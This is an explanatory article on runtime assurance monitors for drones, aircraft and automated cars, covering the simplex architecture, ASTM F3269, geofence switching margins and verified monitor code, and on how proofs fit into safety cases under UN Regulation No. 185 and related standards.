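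The FAA has a different concern, that the draft standard concentrates on how developers build a network and not enough on the finished product. The agency wants measurements of the network itself, including how much its output changes when an input changes slightly, which bounds can establish. It prefers to learn from individual projects and began with an easy one. Collins built a small network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, who can ignore it. The function is Level D, and the FAA has approved a way for Collins to show compliance.

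## Monitors that limit software which cannot be verified

If engineers cannot verify a controller well enough, they can run it under a monitor that switches control to a simpler, verified backup before the vehicle becomes unsafe. This is called runtime assurance, and its basic form is the simplex architecture. The safety proof covers the monitor, the switch and the backup, so the unverified controller can be a neural network, a commercial autopilot without published source code, or even a person.

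*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that took over from a person. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at almost nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system needed no information about the pilot's condition, because it only had to calculate whether the aircraft was about to hit the ground.

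For the same reason, verification does not become harder as the complex controller grows more complicated, and engineers need not repeat it when they change that controller. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers should still have some confidence in the controller itself.

### One cycle

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, divides the verified part into an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. They repeat the following cycle many times a second:

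1. **Inputs.** The input manager rejects impossible data, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees. It also checks whether independent measurements agree, for instance whether a change in position fits the measured speed.
2. **Check.** The monitor compares the vehicle's state, the complex controller's latest command, or both, with a trigger threshold.
3. **Decision.** Within the threshold, the switch passes on the complex controller's command. Beyond it, the monitor selects a recovery function and the switch passes on that function's command instead.
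4. **Recovery.** The recovery function keeps the vehicle within its outer limits, for example by braking. If it brings the vehicle back inside the threshold, the monitor may return control to the complex controller.

The system has failed if the vehicle crosses the outer limits, and recovery takes time and space, so the threshold has to lie inside those limits. A vehicle may stay between the threshold and the outer limits indefinitely. For example, a drone may hover near a boundary until someone collects it.

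Some designs have no separate backup and instead change the complex controller's command only as much as needed to keep the vehicle safe, which makes interventions smoother.

### What has to be proved

A vehicle can be within its limits and already beyond rescue. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit the wall, but it will. They therefore distinguish the allowed states from a smaller safe set S, which the vehicle never leaves while the backup is in control:

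x(t₀) ∈ S → x(t) ∈ S for all t ≥ t₀

where x(t) is the vehicle's state at time t. This is the same idea as the invariant for the braking car. The monitor has to switch while the vehicle is still in S, and engineers have to prove three things about the design.

The monitor checks only at intervals, so at each check it must establish that the vehicle cannot leave S before the backup can take effect. Since the proof assumes nothing about the complex controller, it must cover every command the vehicle could carry out.

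The backup must keep the vehicle safe starting from any state in which it can take over. For example, a drone may be banking steeply with little battery charge left when the backup takes control.

If the backup returned control exactly at the threshold, the complex controller could immediately push the vehicle over it again. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) solves this by returning control only when the drone has reached a smaller region well inside the safe one.

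The researchers tested SOTER on a surveillance drone, in simulation and in flight. With off-the-shelf autopilot software, the drone overshot its route at high speed and hit obstacles. Under SOTER it stayed safe, even when the researchers deliberately added bugs to the complex controller. They protected the route planner, the motion controller and the battery with separate modules and proved that the guarantees still hold when the modules run together. However, they assumed that all obstacles were stationary and known in advance, that there was no wind, and that the drone's estimate of its own position was accurate within set bounds.

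### A drone near a geofence

A geofence is a virtual boundary that a drone must not cross. Suppose a drone flies straight towards one at 12 metres per second. The backup brakes at 4 metres per second squared, and braking starts 0.5 seconds after the drone measures its position. If v is the speed, r the reaction time, b the braking deceleration and e the largest position error, the monitor has to switch when the measured distance to the fence is at least

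d = v·r + v²/(2b) + e

With no position error, the drone covers 6 metres before it starts to brake and 18 metres while braking, so the latest safe switching point is 24 metres from the fence. If the switch happens at 23 metres, the drone is still legally inside at that moment but will stop a metre outside.

If the measured position can be wrong by 3 metres, the switching point moves to 27 metres from the fence. Without this allowance, a drone that measures its distance from the fence as 24 metres might be only 21 metres away and would stop 3 metres beyond it.

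A real monitor needs a larger margin than that. If it receives a position five times a second, the drone may pass the switching point just after a reading and go undetected for up to 0.2 seconds. Waiting for three consecutive readings past the switching point, so that one faulty reading does not end the flight, adds another 0.4 seconds.

| Included in the calculation | Added distance | Switching point |
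|---|---|---|
| Braking | 18 m | 18 m |
| Reaction time of 0.5 s | 6 m | 24 m |
| Position error of up to 3 m | 3 m | 27 m |
| Wait of up to 0.2 s for the next reading | 2.4 m | 29.4 m |
| Two more readings to confirm | 4.8 m | 34.2 m |

The 34.2 metres is enough only if the drone holds its speed until the backup takes over, and an unverified controller might accelerate. If it accelerated at 2 metres per second squared for the whole 1.1 seconds, the drone would reach 14.2 metres per second and need 42.6 metres. A tailwind that weakened the braking would increase that distance further.

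The distance shrinks quickly at lower speeds. At a steady 4 metres per second, the table's calculation gives 9.4 metres. A monitor that recalculates the threshold from the current speed therefore lets the drone work close to the fence when it flies slowly.

### Handing control over and back in a car

*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, from Hasuo's group, proves general theorems about such switching for cars. In these theorems, the complex controller is an unknown program, and the monitor uses an RSS condition as its threshold. The main thing to prove is that the backup's starting condition holds at the moment of the switch, whatever the complex controller has done.

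A monitor that switches to the backup as soon as the gap is no longer greater than the RSS distance switches when the two are equal. A backup proved safe only for larger gaps would then start from a state that its proof does not cover. The group therefore proved a slightly weaker guarantee, which allows the gap to equal the RSS distance and still rules out a collision.

They also verified a design with two backups for a car that has to pull over. One backup follows the group's rule for pulling over, whose proof assumes that the other vehicles keep a constant speed. If one of them brakes or accelerates, the other backup takes over and only keeps the RSS distance. The theorem guarantees that the car reaches its stopping place without a collision if the other vehicles' speeds stay constant. If they change, it guarantees only that the car does not run into anyone, provided nobody hits it from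 behind.

To stop control from switching back and forth forever, the group requires a larger safety margin for returning control than for taking it away. This alone does not guarantee that the manoeuvre ends, so they add either a limit on the number of switches, after which the backup keeps control, or a timer. The timer makes the backup run for a minimum period each time and keep control permanently after a deadline.

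Simulations with a research planner from Mazda produced no collisions, and the automated car reached the hard shoulder whenever the other vehicles did not brake. In one run, another car braked for half a second while the automated car was accelerating to merge. The distance-keeping backup took over and returned control two seconds after the braking ended, and the automated car merged into the gap it had originally planned to use. When the other car braked for two seconds, that gap was no longer safe, so the automated car merged further back. These runs show that the car can still complete a manoeuvre after the backup takes over, but not how often real traffic would trigger the backup.

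### What F3269 lets an applicant argue

Aviation authorities normally expect developers to build each piece of software to standards such as DO-178C. Under F3269, an applicant could instead argue that an unverified function cannot make the aircraft unsafe because verified parts limit its effects. The function could be a neural network, or a car component with a long service record but no aviation paperwork. The applicant could also update the complex function after certification with little new approval work.

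ASTM published the first edition of F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), for unmanned aircraft only. ASTM lists the 2021 edition, F3269-21, as active. This edition was still written with unmanned aircraft in mind, but it may also apply to piloted aircraft and ground systems.

The standard shifts the burden of proof from the complex function to the monitor. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues (2021) explain the reasoning behind the current edition of the standard, which they helped to draft. If a failure of the complex function could be catastrophic, the monitor, the switch and the backup all need the highest assurance level. The approach saves work only if these parts are much simpler than the function they guard.

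Applicants also have to work out where the protection applies. In ASTM's terms, the coverage is

D = D_monitor ∩ D_recovery

which is the set of operating conditions in which some monitor can detect misbehaviour and some recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. Suppose a monitor works day and night, but the backup needs daylight to land. The aircraft may then use the complex function only by day.

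The standard requires ("shall") designers to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, and to prevent harmful jolts when control changes. It only recommends ("should") that they keep false alarms acceptably rare and avoid frequent switching. A design that switches frequently could therefore comply if each switch is smooth, so an assessor has to ask about the frequency of switching separately.

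### Checking GE's geofence monitor

General Electric built a system that limits an open-source autopilot, following the F3269 standard. *Formal Verification Tool Evaluation For Unmanned Aircraft Containing Complex Functions* (Herencia-Zapana, Lopez and colleagues, 2020) compares formal tools with the company's usual methods on the system's geofence monitor. One engineer, who knew the usual tool well but knew little about formal methods, worked through seven requirements using both approaches.

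| Task | Usual method | Formal method |
|---|---|---|
| Write, analyse and correct the requirements | 5 hours | 18 hours |
| Produce 30 test cases | 20 hours | under a minute |
| Total as reported | 25 hours | 19 hours |

The formal method took 24% less time overall, entirely because the tool generated the tests. The figure somewhat overstates the saving, because the engineer did not do that step, which requires someone who knows the tool. The researchers estimated that the saving would grow to 51% for 50 requirements as users gained experience, but that is little more than a guess, because the study covered only one engineer and seven requirements.

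The faults the tools found are better evidence. The team wrote contracts for six blocks of the monitor's design and used NASA's CoCoSim tool to check them. CoCoSim proved four and returned counterexamples for the other two, because the team had not properly limited the size of a geofence or dealt with the precision of position calculations at its edge. After simple corrections, CoCoSim proved all six.

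Another requirement defines whether the drone is inside a fence using the coordinates of the fence's corners and the drone's y-coordinate, but not its x-coordinate. This works if the corner coordinates are relative to the drone, which the requirement does not state. With fixed map coordinates, a drone at (150, 50) would count as inside a 100-metre square whose corner is at (0, 0). A contract that copied the formula would have the same problem, as the SAMS team found with its test for convex shapes.

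### From specification to monitor code

A monitor also has to run as designed. NASA's Copilot language lets engineers write a monitor as a short specification, from which a compiler generates C code. The specification describes streams, which are sequences of values over time. Some come from sensors, and the engineer defines others from those. When a true-or-false stream becomes true, the monitor calls a trigger, a function that can raise an alarm or start a recovery.

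Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, use the example of a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures and turns the heating on when the average is below 18°C and off when it is above 21°C. The stream of temperatures is infinite, but the C program stores only five values and overwrites the oldest at each step. All five start at 19.5. A reading of 38.2 raises the average to 23.2, so the "heat off" trigger fires. A reading of 5.9 then lowers the average to 20.5, and neither trigger fires.

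The researchers built CopilotVerifier to prove that such a C program does exactly what its specification describes. Proving the whole compiler correct would have taken years, so the tool checks each generated program separately. It uses a bisimulation, a proof that two systems stay in matching states for ever:

1. The specification and the program start in matching states. For the thermostat, the five stored values equal the first five values of the stream.
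2. If the states match before a step, they match after it. The tool uses symbols instead of particular temperatures, so this covers every possible reading.
3. At every step, both call the same triggers with the same values.

By induction, the two always behave alike. For the thermostat, an automatic solver has to prove five small statements about the start and 44 about the step, 30 of which state that the program never reads or writes outside its array.

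When the researchers ran the tool on Copilot's test examples, they found several bugs in the compiler, including unsafe memory access and wrong C code. One bug made the function that gives the sign of a number return 1 for zero, instead of the 0 that the specification required. The developers have fixed all the bugs.

CopilotVerifier also handled a monitor that detects when a drone is no longer "well clear" of other aircraft, and it proved the main statement in less than a second. By default, the tool treats floating-point operations as uninterpreted functions, so it proves that the C program performs the same operations in the same order as the specification, but not that rounding is harmless or that the program never divides by zero.

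The proof depends on other software too. CopilotVerifier analyses the code that Clang, a C compiler, produces with optimisation switched off. If engineers fly an optimised version, they have to trust that Clang optimised it correctly. Engineers must also trust the tool's mathematical models of Copilot and of Clang's output. They write the trigger functions themselves and must make sure that these do not alter the monitor's memory.

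NASA's Langley Research Center has flown monitors verified in this way on drones, where they warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. To justify the flights, the team combined the proofs with randomised tests and measurements of memory use. CopilotVerifier checks the code only against its specification, so if an engineer set the geofence threshold at 18 metres instead of 34, the proof would still succeed and the code would trigger braking too late.

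### When the monitor cannot help

A monitor depends on sensors that it often shares with the controller it checks. Suppose the geofence monitor switches at a measured 27 metres from the fence, but a GPS fault makes the measured position wrong by 20 metres. The drone is actually 7 metres from the fence, needs 24 metres to stop, and ends up 17 metres outside. GE's system compares positions from two antennas, which can expose a fault in one of them but probably not interference that shifts both equally. In a car, a monitor that uses the same camera as the main system will miss the same pedestrian. A separate radar would help, but it would add hardware and cause more false alarms.

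Some vehicles have no action that is safe everywhere. A multi-rotor drone can hover until its battery runs low, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German cargo drone whose monitor ends the flight if the drone leaves its geofence. This is acceptable because the route crosses unpopulated land, but it would not be acceptable over a city. In a swarm, one drone's emergency manoeuvre can disrupt the others. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) points out that F3269 provides no way to tell the rest of the swarm why a drone has switched to an emergency manoeuvre, and proposes sharing that information so the other drones can replan.

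Frequent interventions make a vehicle less useful. In a field 100 metres wide, the 34-metre switching distance leaves a strip only 32 metres wide where the drone can fly at full speed towards either side. A smaller margin would give it more room but rely on better sensors or brakes. The monitor can also keep a vehicle safe but still let it fail at its job. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing monitors mainly check for dangers such as collisions or leaving the road. It proposes also checking whether a command still lets the car reach its remaining checkpoints within its budget.

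### Approval that widens with experience

Monitors can also enforce the limits of a certificate by starting a safe manoeuvre when conditions go beyond those the authority approved. In *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022) propose that authorities set these limits by approving particular uses in particular contexts, such as parcel delivery in a suburb, and revise the limits as evidence accumulates. They compare this with American drug regulation, which allows limited uses under supervision before wider ones.

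Testing would have three stages, and developers could return to an earlier one at any time. It would begin in the laboratory, with formal models of the vehicle and its surroundings. Developers would then test the vehicle in controlled real-world settings and look for situations in which it fails. Finally, the vehicle would operate in the approved contexts under close supervision, which the authority would relax as results came in.

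Their example is a delivery drone that must land wherever it is if it loses its radio connection. The fallback is itself a hazard, because the drone may land on a delivery robot. The researchers modelled the streets as a grid, with one probability of losing the connection and another of regaining it. The drone has to satisfy

¬crash U goal

or in words: no crash until it has delivered the parcel. If the two probabilities are equal, a model checker finds that the drone can succeed at least 93% of the time. Tests might then show that they differ, and the developers would recalculate. They could limit the drone to areas where the chance of losing the connection is at most 15%, fit a better radio, or let it land on roofs. With roofs available, the drone succeeds whatever the probabilities are, but it may have to wait so long that the model must include its battery.

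Staged approval would let authorities learn from real operation instead of having to foresee everything. Bakirtzis and colleagues acknowledge that it would need new law to define the stages, and that formal methods cannot determine how much risk is acceptable. The comparison with drugs also has two weaknesses. Unlike patients in a drug trial, people walking under a test drone have not consented to take part. A software update can also make earlier evidence irrelevant, whereas a drug stays the same after its trial.

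Supervised operation, like test flying, cannot provide enough trials to show that a failure is very rare. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) suggests using Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical result, to calculate in advance how many trials a developer needs. The inequality requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ trials, even with no failures, to show with 99% confidence that a system fails at most once in a billion trials. A formula better suited to rare failures reduces this to about 4.6 billion, which is still far more than a supervised trial could provide. Authorities could reasonably widen an approval because a drone rarely loses its connection, but not because it has had no catastrophic failure so far.

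## Using proofs in a safety case

A developer who applies for approval may have a proof about a controller, a report on brake tests and a record of supervised driving. Each supports a different conclusion, and none shows by itself that the vehicle is safe. The developer has to explain in the safety case how they together support the claim that it is.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "the car stops for pedestrians". Evidence is the record of a test, an analysis or a proof. An argument is the reason some evidence, or a group of smaller claims, is enough to support a larger claim. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes this structure as a hierarchy, in which the lower claims draw on concrete evidence and serve as evidence for the claims above them.

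Engineers often draw the hierarchy in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard set of shapes and arrows. A rectangle holds a claim, which GSN calls a goal. A parallelogram holds a strategy, the reasoning that splits a goal into smaller ones, and a circle holds a piece of evidence. Other shapes hold assumptions, justifications and context, such as the ODD. A diamond under a goal means nobody has developed that part of the argument yet. The arrows may not form a loop, because a claim would then support itself.

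Suppose a developer wants to show that a driverless shuttle does not hit stationary obstacles on its route. The strategy is to prove that the controller always leaves room to stop, then show that the proof applies to the real shuttle. This strategy splits the top claim into five subclaims.

| Claim | Evidence | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The model satisfies the formula | A proof in KeYmaera X | The controller accepts an acceleration that leaves too little room |
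| The formula captures what people mean by hitting an obstacle | Review by engineers and the shuttle's operator | The formula covers objects on the road, and the roof hits a low branch |
| The environment model matches the route | Brake tests and sensor trials | Wet leaves halve the braking |
| The tool's result is correct | Inspection of the prover's small core | A bug lets the prover accept a false theorem |
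| The shuttle behaves like the model | Proofs about the code and tests on the hardware | A software update adds a delay before braking |

The proof supports only the first of the five claims. The second claim concerns the semantic gap, and the third matters for the same reason worn tyres mattered for the RSS distance. A runtime monitor that measures braking can supply evidence for the third claim as long as the shuttle is in service.

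Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) makes a missing branch of an argument easy to notice, but it is less helpful for spotting a weak one. A diagram that cites brake tests would look the same whether the developer had tested on wet roads or only on dry asphalt. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) notes that GSN emphasises an argument's structure and offers limited guidance on whether the evidence is good enough.

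### How road rules came to rely on arguments

Type approval traditionally relied on fixed tests. For example, a car had to stop within a certain distance from a certain speed, and anyone with a test track could repeat the measurement. Traffic varies too much for a fixed list of tests to cover it.

*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) explains that UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, contains two sorts of requirement. Some are specific, such as the permitted following distance, and a manufacturer can show that it meets them with a table of test results. Others are general and have no strict measure, so the manufacturer has to make a convincing argument, backed by figures, and show how the car responds in the relevant scenarios. Proofs fit the specific requirements better, since the following distance, for example, is already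 expressed as a formula.

Developers of driver assistance systems could make their safety case by collecting the documents the standards required. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) argues that this is no longer enough for automated driving, because someone has to explain how each piece of evidence contributes to safety.

The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, combines both approaches. It sets performance requirements and tests, and also requires the manufacturer to provide documentation demonstrating that the system is free of unreasonable risk to vehicle occupants and other road users, in the relevant scenarios and throughout the system's lifetime.

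The new UN Regulation No. 185 on type approval relies even more on argument. According to a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, a co-chair of the drafting group, said the draft depended more on the safety case, in-service monitoring and the manufacturer's safety management system than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A safety management system consists of the manufacturer's procedures for finding and controlling risks.

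Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The UN's vehicle forum, WP.29, voted for it on 24 June 2026, but it falls under a 1958 treaty whose procedure takes longer than the month or so that UN News expected. In a notification dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the treaty's members six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation counts as adopted at the end of January 2027 and enters into force the same day. It will not bind a country that has objected or has given notice that it will not apply it yet.

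### Where a proof fits under Regulation No. 185

Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the regulation's provisions on test coverage. Foretellix sells software for measuring such coverage, so it has an interest in stressing these provisions. A manufacturer must describe how it finds scenarios of normal driving, imminent danger and system failure. It must also state which metrics and targets it uses to decide that its tests reasonably cover the ODD and its boundaries. Assessors consider the results from simulation, test tracks and public roads together. They can reject a safety case if the tests do not reasonably cover foreseeable conditions.

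The provisions that Foretellix quotes neither mention formal verification nor rule it out. A manufacturer could cite a proof as evidence for a claim, for instance that its car keeps a safe following distance at every speed. It probably could not drop many tests, because the assessors judge test coverage separately. In aviation, by contrast, DO-333 lets a proof replace certain tests.

A proof could help the manufacturer decide what to test. If a theorem assumes that the car brakes at 4 metres per second squared or more, the most informative tests use heavy loads, worn tyres and slippery roads, because the car might brake less sharply in those conditions. Tests at twenty more speeds on a dry track would add little, because the theorem already covers every speed.

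GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) reports that WP.29 was due to consider draft guidance on interpreting the rules in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027. The draft covers the structure of the safety case (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). If it included even one example of a proof used as evidence, manufacturers would have a better idea of what an authority will accept.

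Regulators are already discussing amendments. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises papers for an October 2026 meeting. One, from the United Kingdom, identifies requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no specific assessment provision. Another, from Japan, proposes examining whether "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions, need requirements of their own. The shuttle's argument would not work for a car with such a system, because the car has no separate controller to prove anything about. The developer would have to prove something about a monitor instead.

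### Approval before sale and self-certification

The 1958 treaty covers countries with type approval, such as Japan and the members of the EU. WP.29 therefore prepared a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes a GTR as a non-binding template that leaves each country to decide whether and how to implement it.

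| Rules | Legal force | Who judges the manufacturer's case |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Binding in the countries that apply it | A type approval authority, before sale |
| GTR No. 26 | None until a country implements it | An assessor that the country designates |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Binding in the EU | A type approval authority, before sale |
| New US federal guidance, in preparation | Voluntary | Nobody has to approve it |

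In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates defects afterwards. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) asked for opinions on the draft GTR, including its requirement to submit a "valid Safety Case". The agency has since begun updating its guidance on automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs lists the safety case among the possible chapters, and the comment period runs until at least July 2027. States can go further than the federal government. California issues its own permits for driverless cars, and its motor vehicle department proposed in 2025 that applicants submit a safety case.

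Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, told NHTSA that without independent assessment, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations", with the manufacturer alone deciding whether its car was safe enough. It suggested that the agency or outside experts evaluate the claims.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car manufacturers and suppliers, supports safety cases but opposes official review before deployment. It argues that such a review would amount to type approval, which NHTSA has no power to carry out. It also says that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as the GTR calls for. The draft left open whether independent reviewers may work for the manufacturer, what qualifications they need and who is responsible if they approve a faulty case.

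The objection that there are too few qualified reviewers applies especially to proofs. A reviewer of the shuttle's case has to understand both differential dynamic logic and how brakes behave on wet leaves. But a shortage of reviewers is a poor reason to skip review. An unreviewed proof may well be more misleading than an unreviewed test report, because readers who cannot follow the mathematics may accept "proved safe" without looking at the assumptions.

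### What the industry standards ask for

Regulations leave much of the detail to standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers functions that are inadequate even when they work as designed. Both recommend a safety case. Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues point out in *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) that ISO 26262 lists formal methods only for software architecture and individual software units. At these levels, engineers treat a program as something that turns inputs into outputs. The standard makes no recommendation about using formal methods on the whole loop, in which the car's actions change what it senses next. Most proofs about vehicle motion concern that loop, so a manufacturer has to justify using them without guidance from the standard.

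UL 4600, which the American organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, lists topics that the safety case for a driverless vehicle should address but leaves the choice of methods to the developer. A proof is therefore as acceptable in principle as a test, provided that the developer explains in the safety case what the proof contributes.

Developers can also consult published patterns for such arguments. The consortium MISRA issued guidelines in 2019 that covered only the safety case for ISO 26262. In 2020 it added an argument covering the subject of ISO 21448. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) describes its working group's further aim of establishing what a safety argument needs for vehicles with high or full driving automation.

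### From an acceptable accident rate to a theorem

The Alliance also objected to the draft GTR's requirement that the system's driving behaviour "shall not cause collisions". It called this unachievable, because dirt can cover sensors, other people behave unpredictably and cars take time to stop. It would prefer a standard of no unreasonable risk. Proofs are as absolute as the draft's requirement, but a safety case usually has to show that collisions are rare enough.

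Krook and colleagues, two of whom worked at the Swedish driving-software company Zenseact, offer a way to connect the two. They begin with a "risk norm", the minimum average time between accidents of a given severity. For pedestrians, the norm depends on the speed of the impact. They then estimate how often a pedestrian will get in the car's way, which on urban roads at 50 km/h they assume happens once in 1,000 hours. If E is the average time between these encounters and N is the norm, the probability p that an encounter ends in an impact has to satisfy

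p ≤ E/N

because impacts then happen on average at least N hours apart.

| Impact speed | Risk norm | Encounters that may end this way, urban roads at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 km/h | 100,000 hours | 1 in 100 |
| 10 to 20 km/h | 1 million hours | 1 in 1,000 |
| 20 to 30 km/h | 10 million hours | 1 in 10,000 |
| 30 to 40 km/h | 100 million hours | 1 in 100,000 |
| Over 40 km/h | 1 billion hours | 1 in 1 million |

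On a highway at 100 km/h, the assumed rate is one encounter in 10 million hours, so one encounter in 100 could end in an impact at over 40 km/h. The overall accident rate is the same, but a driver walking along the hard shoulder after a breakdown might reasonably object to this risk. Because the norm limits accidents per hour of driving, it gives little protection to people in rare situations.

The developer then writes the requirement as an absolute formula, that the car never hits a pedestrian, and models the parts of the car and its surroundings. The tool tries to prove that the formula follows from these models. If it succeeds, each model becomes the specification for the corresponding part. For example, the proof may need the car's true acceleration a never to exceed the acceleration a_req that the planner requests:

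a ≤ a_req

When the planner commands braking at 4 metres per second squared, the car must brake at least that hard. The brake engineers can work to this requirement without reading the proof.

The rates come back in at this point. Suppose the proof rests on three assumptions: the sensors detect the pedestrian in time, the brakes deliver what the planner requests, and the pedestrian moves no faster than the ODD model allows. If all three hold, there is no impact. Every impact therefore involves at least one broken assumption, which gives

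P(impact) ≤ P(detection fails) + P(braking fails) + P(pedestrian exceeds the model)

This is true even if the failures are related, as when heavy rain both hides the pedestrian and lengthens the braking distance. The developer can divide the permitted probability among the assumptions. If every failure might lead to the worst kind of impact, the total at 50 km/h is one in a million, and the developer might assign half of that to detection.

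A proof is much better than testing at finding unsafe decisions that may cause no harm during a test. For example, a car may decide to pass a pedestrian who is standing so close to the road that it could not stop in time if she stepped out. If she stays where she is, the test looks like a success. Krook and colleagues note that such an error becomes apparent only if the pedestrian enters the road, which may be long after the decision. The prover checks every moment at which she could step out, so it finds the error whether or not she does so in a test.

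They also argue that the proof can reduce testing. Engineers can sometimes check an assumption in "open loop", which means testing a component on prepared inputs without needing the whole car to react to its surroundings. For example, they can measure the brakes on a track and run new detection software on old recordings.

To show with 95% confidence that detection fails at most once in two million encounters, engineers still need about six million encounters without a failure. At one encounter per 1,000 hours of driving, that would take six billion hours on the road. Recordings of people near the road accumulate far faster, but the developer then has to show that the recordings represent the encounters that matter.

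The Swedish method also leaves some of the shuttle's five claims to other people. It models the car's functions but not the details of its software and hardware. Krook and colleagues also exclude the correctness of the proof tools, for which they refer developers to a general argument by Ibrahim Habli and Tim Kelly.

### Arguments assembled by software

Safety cases for real vehicles are large, and software can generate some of the repetitive parts. Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Josef Pohl, at NASA's Ames Research Center, tried this for the Swift, an experimental unmanned aircraft (*Heterogeneous Aviation Safety Cases*, 2012). Engineers wrote the upper part of the argument by hand from a hazard analysis. For the lower part, a verification tool called AutoCert checked flight software against a formal specification, and another program turned its proofs into pieces of argument. The team then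 joined the two parts.

The generated part of the safety case is more useful than a one-line reference to "formal verification results" because it lists what the tool proved and what it assumed. The point where it joins the handwritten part needs the most careful reading. The handwritten claim might be that the autopilot keeps the aircraft stable, while the theorem below it is that the program calculates a control command according to a certain equation. Control engineers have to judge whether that equation keeps the aircraft stable, because a program that assembles arguments can't determine this.

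In *Formal Model-Based Assurance Cases in Isabelle/SACM* (2020), Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues wrote part of the safety case for an autonomous underwater vehicle inside the proof assistant Isabelle, using SACM, a standard data format for such arguments. An engineer can still write claims in English, but the claims contain links to definitions, models and theorems that Isabelle has processed. If someone deletes a theorem or changes a definition so that a proof fails, Isabelle reports an error, and the engineer can trace which claims are affected.

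The case study models the vehicle's behaviour in RoboChart, a graphical language for robots based on state machines, and uses Isabelle to show that the model satisfies the requirements. It also adds the standard units of measurement to Isabelle, which then rejects a requirement that compares a distance in metres with a speed. The study covers a fragment of the argument for a demonstrator, so it shows that the approach is workable but not that an authority would accept the result.

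Such links matter more now that manufacturers update software after sale. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* notes that engineers traditionally wrote safety cases by hand, often as a final step, and that researchers have moved towards building them from models and extending them throughout development. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* adds a layer of argument to the design process. Consumer Reports wants claims to remain valid through updates, while the Alliance for Automotive Innovation fears that extensive documentation will freeze specifications and slow improvements.

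A case divided by component, like the Swedish one, could partly address both concerns. If the manufacturer changes its brake supplier, engineers repeat the tests of a ≤ a_req, and the proof still holds. If they retrain the detection network, they measure its failures again. If they change the planner, they run the proof again, which takes computer time and perhaps some expert help. Dividing the case this way doesn't save work if a change affects an assumption that nobody wrote down.

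The same division would suit a proposal from the United Kingdom and its Vehicle Certification Agency, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises. They are considering whether authorities could approve an automated driving system as a separate unit, as they do with lights and tyres, so that a supplier would not need a full assessment for every type of vehicle. The paper mentions difficulties, including how to split the requirements, whether companies would withhold information from each other and who would be legally responsible. A proof can help split the requirements, because its assumptions about the brakes and sensors list what the supplier needs from the vehicle manufacturer. TÜV Süd Rail's letter for the SAMS software in Bremen similarly left certain duties to the company that built the software into a vehicle.

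### Whether to formalise the argument itself

In all these examples, a proof is one piece of evidence in an argument that people read and judge. Some researchers want to write the argument in logic too, so that software can check whether each claim follows from the claims that support it.

John Rushby made the case for this in *Formalism in Safety Cases* (2010). In later work he distinguished doubts about the reasoning from doubts about the facts. If software can settle the first, reviewers have more time for the second, which need human judgement. Suppose a safety case contains these two claims:

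- The controller stops the car for every reported pedestrian who is at least 20 metres away.
- The detection software reports every pedestrian within 40 metres.

The conclusion drawn from these premises is that the car stops for every pedestrian. A busy reviewer might accept this inference. A verification tool would reject it and could return a counterexample, such as a child who runs out from between parked cars 10 metres ahead. The developer then has to add an assumption that nobody appears so close, or make the car drive more slowly past parked cars. Supporters mean this kind of discovery when they say that formal arguments expose missing assumptions.

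Patrick Graydon, a NASA researcher, questioned the idea in *Formal Assurance Arguments* (2015), which surveys the proposals and the evidence for them. He accepts that formal logic can eliminate some errors, but doubts that these errors matter enough to justify the cost. He also warns that writing arguments in formal logic could limit their audience to people who can read it. A brake engineer or an ambulance driver may be able to spot a false assumption, but only if they can understand it.

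Formal notation can also hide a mistake. In the example, the detection team may count a pedestrian as "reported" when she appears in a single video frame, while the controller responds only after half a second of continuous detection. If an engineer uses the same symbol, reported(x), for both, the tool still finds the logic valid. In the English version, someone from either team might have asked what "reported" meant.

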